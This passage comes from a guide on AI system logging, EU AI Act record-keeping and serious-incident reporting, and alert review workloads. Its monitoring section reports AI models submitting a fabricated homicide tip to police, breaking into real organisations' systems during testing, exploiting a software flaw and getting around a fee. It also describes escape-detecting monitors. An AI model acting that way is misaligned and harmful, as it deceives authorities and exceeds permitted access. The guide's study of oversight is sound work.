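| Timestamps | Reasons for their accuracy and precision | To the second, because a recruiter takes several seconds over each application |
| Resource and privacy limits | Reasons for limits on memory, storage, processing power and personal data; related laws, security and retention | Up to 12 GB a year; CVs in a separate store; deletion six months after the final decision |
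| Failure handling | What the system does when, for example, the log's memory is overloaded | The tool stops ranking and alerts IT operations |
| Data structures | The format of the log data; interfaces with other systems | The fields of each entry; the export to the applicant database |

Test results are not on the list. A vendor could describe in detail what happens when storage fills up without ever having filled it.

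Point 2(g) of Annex IV to the AI Act requires the provider's technical documentation to describe how it tested and validated the system, and to include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. These test logs record the provider's tests and are separate from the log the system keeps in use. The point doesn't mention the logging component, but it covers compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, so a provider should include its logging tests. A useful report would give the version tested, the events triggered, the log entries expected and found, and any failures. Point 9 of Annex IV also requires a description of how the provider will evaluate the system's performance after sale.

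The deployer relies on the instructions for use, which Article 13(3)(f) requires to include guidance on logs. For the hiring tool, the instructions should explain every event code, how to export the entries, how to confirm that logging is on, and what an update might change. The outsider who reconstructs a past decision can test the instructions at the same time. They are incomplete if she has to ask the vendor what "inference.rank" means.

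AESIA suggests that points 2(g) and 9 could be enough by themselves to meet the Act's documentation requirements for logs. As good practice, it recommends that the documentation also cover:

- how the provider assessed and designed the records, including their purpose, scope and owners;
- how the system captures them;
- where it stores them;
- security and access controls;
- roles, responsibilities and any training they require;
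- how often someone reviews the storage and security;
- retention needs and periods;
- the laws and standards that apply.

The guide also advises organisations to authorise and document all destruction of records. Without this documentation, testers cannot tell whether a missing entry was destroyed on schedule or never logged.

### Automatic checks for gaps

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 try to automate part of this work by reading documents. *ComplianceAtlas* examines a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire and looks for five kinds of logging gap:

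- the system leaves out required events;
- entries lack required fields, or have no link to the input and output;
- the retention period is under six months;
- people write the log by hand, or the system logs only a sample;
- entries don't identify the system version well enough to reproduce a result.

It uses fixed rules where an answer is clear and a language model where it isn't. Its developers tested it on 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps in accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight. Its precision was 0.80 and its recall was 0.865, which corresponds to finding 32 of the 37 gaps and reporting eight that the experts had not. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.831 out of 1, compared with 0.533 for the best alternative, a general language model given a few examples.

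It scored a perfect 1.00 on retention periods, because it only has to compare the stated period with six months. Only one of the nine systems had a retention gap and only two had any logging gap, so the results are weak evidence of how well it finds logging gaps in general. Its developers warn that it can give false assurance and want a professional to review the output.

The bigger limitation is that the software checks only what a company has written. If the company answers that it keeps logs for six months but its vendor deletes them after 30 days, the answer still passes. The materials for *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act, include a prompt for writing technical documentation that fits a chosen level of compliance, with the instruction to "show it, don't tell it". This is a sensible way to produce test cases, but it also shows that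 detailed and consistent documentation can describe a system that doesn't exist.

Manual reviews can have the same weakness. Buscemi and colleagues match the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, and separate tests of a system's behaviour from "controls", such as reviews of procedures and documents. All four of their checks on record-keeping are controls. They list stress tests and deliberate faults under technical robustness, so an organisation that uses their list should also apply those tests to the logging component.

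A reviewer also has to know which rules apply. *Engaged AI Governance* describes a company that installed the tracing tool Langfuse. An engineer reported that the team could now trace errors that customers had described only vaguely. The review judged the logging only partly compliant because the logs didn't identify the people who verified results. Article 12(3) requires this only for remote biometric identification, so most other systems would not breach it by leaving those people out.

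An automatic check of the documents is a quick way to collect the claims that need testing. If, according to the questionnaire, the company keeps entries for six months, the tester can pick an application from five months ago and ask for its entry. These tests are needed because a document can't show whether a trigger fires, whether an entry matches what happened, or whether two servers agree on the time.

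## Who reads the logs and what happens next

A complete and reliable log is of little use until someone reads it. The staff assistant already produces more text than its owner can read, so a company with money to spend has to decide whether to record more or to read more of what it has. No published survey seems to show how many organisations regularly review their AI logs, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. One of the most detailed recent cases concerns Anthropic.

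### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

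Anthropic had evidently recorded enough to spot the problem, since it could later quote the message and say which fields were empty. But it didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), or on 8 October, according to Anthropic. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's own records after Anthropic contacted them. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

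Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune explains what led Anthropic to the tip, but the company had been searching its records since July. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached real systems during tests, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to CyberScoop, two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

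That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across them in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending five minutes on each of those would have needed more than 400 working years. This later search found no other case as serious as the four break-ins. It may not have covered the Philadelphia test, and even if it did, a false tip would probably not have counted as equally serious.

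Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw or got around a fee. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built a tool that blocked all the reported cases in tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the tool works, because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tool.

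An alert for every form sent to an outside website could have exposed the tip the same night, although a test made up of such tasks might have triggered many other alerts. Recording more would not have helped. It is less clear whether the records of the earlier break-ins were good enough. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had not answered the question the first time.

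The hiring tool has the opposite problem if nobody recorded the overrides, because no amount of reading will make up for missing entries. A company can find out which problem it has by checking whether a useful log entry existed at the time of each of its last few incidents. If one usually did, the company should spend its money on reading the logs.

### Why logs go unread

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects experts' views for NIST, the US standards institute. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, which involved about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The obstacles it lists include logs scattered across many machines, a shortage of staff who understand AI, and too little sharing of information about incidents. It leaves open who should do the monitoring, how often, and how much software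 can do without a person checking.

They also divide monitoring into six kinds, which check whether a system works as intended, runs without interruption, is clear to its users, is secure, follows the rules and benefits people more widely. In a company, different departments usually handle these. The security team may read the assistant's login records every day while nobody checks whether its answers about parental leave are correct.

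### From an alert to a decision

Suppose the hiring tool starts garbling CVs written with a particular screen reader. The time limits below are illustrative, except those in the last row.

| Step | Who acts | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alert | Logging component | It reports five unreadable CVs in a week | At once |
| First review | Recruitment coordinator | She opens the files and finds that all five came from the same screen reader | One working day |
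| Escalation | Company's system owner | He searches older entries and finds 60 more | Two working days |
| Suspension | Head of recruitment | She stops using the rankings, and recruiters read every CV themselves | Same day |
| Notice | Company's system owner | He informs the vendor and the authority | Without undue delay if the tool may present a risk; immediately for a serious incident |

Each person needs a deputy, or the alert will go unanswered until someone returns from holiday. The head of recruitment also needs to be able to suspend the tool without permission from a manager who is under pressure to fill vacancies. The company should agree beforehand which findings require suspension, because a tool that everyone relies on is hard to switch off during a busy week.

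An organisation can suspend only part of what a system does. If the staff assistant starts putting wrong addresses into customer records, the company can remove its access to those records and let it keep drafting letters. For actions that are hard to undo, software can intervene before a person has reviewed them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have stopped the false tip, because that model was meant to have internet access.

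The reviewer should record the result of every alert, including those that need no action, with her reason and the time. These records let the company work out how many of its alerts are false. They also help establish when the company became aware of a problem, which matters for the legal deadlines.

### What 1,000 alerts a month cost

Reviewing 1,000 alerts a month at five minutes each takes about 83 hours, roughly half of a full-time job. Evidence from medicine suggests that people respond badly to too many warnings. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, though many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient. In a 2017 study of primary care, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. Patients who set off many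 reminders may also have had more urgent problems, so overload may not explain the whole effect.

Reviewers can also misjudge an alert they have read. In 2013, security software warned the American retailer Target about malware on its network. Staff reviewed the warnings and decided against immediate follow-up, and the intruders stole about 40 million card numbers.

A company can save time by raising the score at which its classifier sends an alert. Suppose that 100 of the assistant's 1,000 monthly alerts are real, and that higher scores are more often right:

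| Classifier's score | Alerts | Real cases | Review time | Time per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 | 8 hours | 8 minutes |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 25 hours | 50 minutes |
| Low | 600 | 10 | 50 hours | 5 hours |

Dropping the low scores would save 50 hours a month but miss ten real cases, so each of those cases takes five hours to find on average. Five hours is reasonable for finding a leaked payroll, but not for finding a rude email. It makes sense to set a lower threshold for salary data and a higher one for minor breaches of the rules.

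Suppose the reviewer has 40 hours a month. The high and medium alerts take 33 of them. She could spend the rest on a random sample of prompts that set off no alert, since the classifier may be missing a whole type of misuse. At a minute each, she could read 400 a month. If she found no misuse in a year's sample of 4,800, the rate among such prompts would probably be below 0.06%, or about 60 a month. She would have to open many innocent employees' prompts, so she should see them without names. She should also check a few low-scoring alerts each month, in case real misuse becomes more common among them.

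If the company kept all 1,000 alerts a month, she could review only 480 of them. Working in order of arrival, she would reach an alert from the end of the sixth month about six and a half months later, and by then the company might have deleted the entry. The 83 hours cover only a first look. If every real case needs another hour of investigation, the 90 cases with high and medium scores would add 90 hours, more than the first review.

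### Serious incidents and the deadlines in Article 73

Some cases have to go to the authorities. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident, which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply;
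- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did. There is also a final deadline, which runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
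| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. If the facts are not yet clear, the provider can send an incomplete report first. The reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, so a recruiting company that waits 12 days before telling its vendor may leave the vendor only three days to report.

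The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would give deployers 24 hours to inform the provider of an incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties would pass to the deployer. If its vendor is closed for the weekend, a small company could therefore have to report an incident in software it doesn't understand.

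The draft counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, so a drift alarm can be the first sign of a reportable case. But it interprets the third item in the definition narrowly, so that a breach of fundamental rights would be reportable only if it interfered significantly with those rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The vendor then would not have to report a single misread CV, but it probably would have to report a fault that shut out blind applicants at many companies. The words "large scale" do not appear in the Act's definition, so a provider that relies on them to justify not reporting is taking a risk.

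After an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. Before it informs the authority, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates, disabled monitoring tools and modified log files among its examples of factors to consider. A vendor that rushes out a repair could therefore destroy evidence. It should copy the faulty version and its logs, inform the authority, and then repair the system. Meanwhile, the recruiting company can protect applicants by not using the rankings, and it should pause scheduled deletion.

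For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so the maker of an insulin system would report an overdose under the medical device rules.

Article 73, like Article 72, was not postponed, but it will probably have little practical effect on the hiring tool's vendor until December 2027. The guidance may change before then. The European Commission took comments on the draft guidance until November 2025 and published a draft reporting form with it. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on reporting serious incidents among its work for 2026.

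### What to put in the purchase contract

For the hiring tool, the vendor has the scores, the model versions and the errors from all its customers. The recruiting company has the overrides, the final decisions, the complaints and perhaps the applicants' sex. If women start dropping out of the shortlists, neither can explain it alone. As well as the terms on export and retention, the contract should therefore secure:

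- a named contact on each side who can be reached at weekends;
- a copy of the entries for any application within one working day of a request;
- a warning when the vendor finds a fault at another customer that could affect this one;
- notice before the model changes, and a stored copy of the old version;
- regular delivery of pseudonymised overrides and complaints to the vendor;
- agreement on who writes the report to the authority, without letting the other side delay it;
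- a ban on changing the system or its logs after an incident until both sides have copies and the authority has been informed;
- matching commitments from the firm that supplies the language model;
- permission to show the logs to auditors, authorities and courts despite any confidentiality clause.

A small customer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still prefer a vendor with a good export function and save its own copy of the log every week.

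Evidence that passes between companies is also easier to challenge. The chain of custody is the record of who has held the evidence and what they did with it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify the chain of custody across organisations as a gap in current research. The contract can fill part of this gap by requiring the vendor to record who made each export and send a hash with it. The company can then show that the file it gives an authority is the one it received.

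### Who else can see the logs

Authorities can ask providers for the logs under their control, and Article 26(12) requires deployers to cooperate with any action an authority takes over a high-risk system (European Commission). When an incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority that receives the report must inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. An auditor the company hires sees only what the company and the vendor agree to show.

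A rejected applicant can use the GDPR to ask for her own data, including her score and rank, but not the entries of the people who did better. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR also requires an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, so a bare list of fields would not be enough. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect a person.

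In 2023 the same court ruled on access logs in the case of a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank and wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. It held that he was entitled to know when and why they had done so, but not normally who they were. An applicant could therefore learn that a recruiter opened her file three times, but not normally the recruiter's name. The recruiter can ask for the records of her own review times.

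Courts can demand much more. OpenAI, for example, had to hand over 20 million chats. In Europe, new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured patient presents a plausible claim against the maker of an insulin system, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker fails to do so, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The rules cover injuries and damage to property but not discrimination, so they would not help the rejected applicant.
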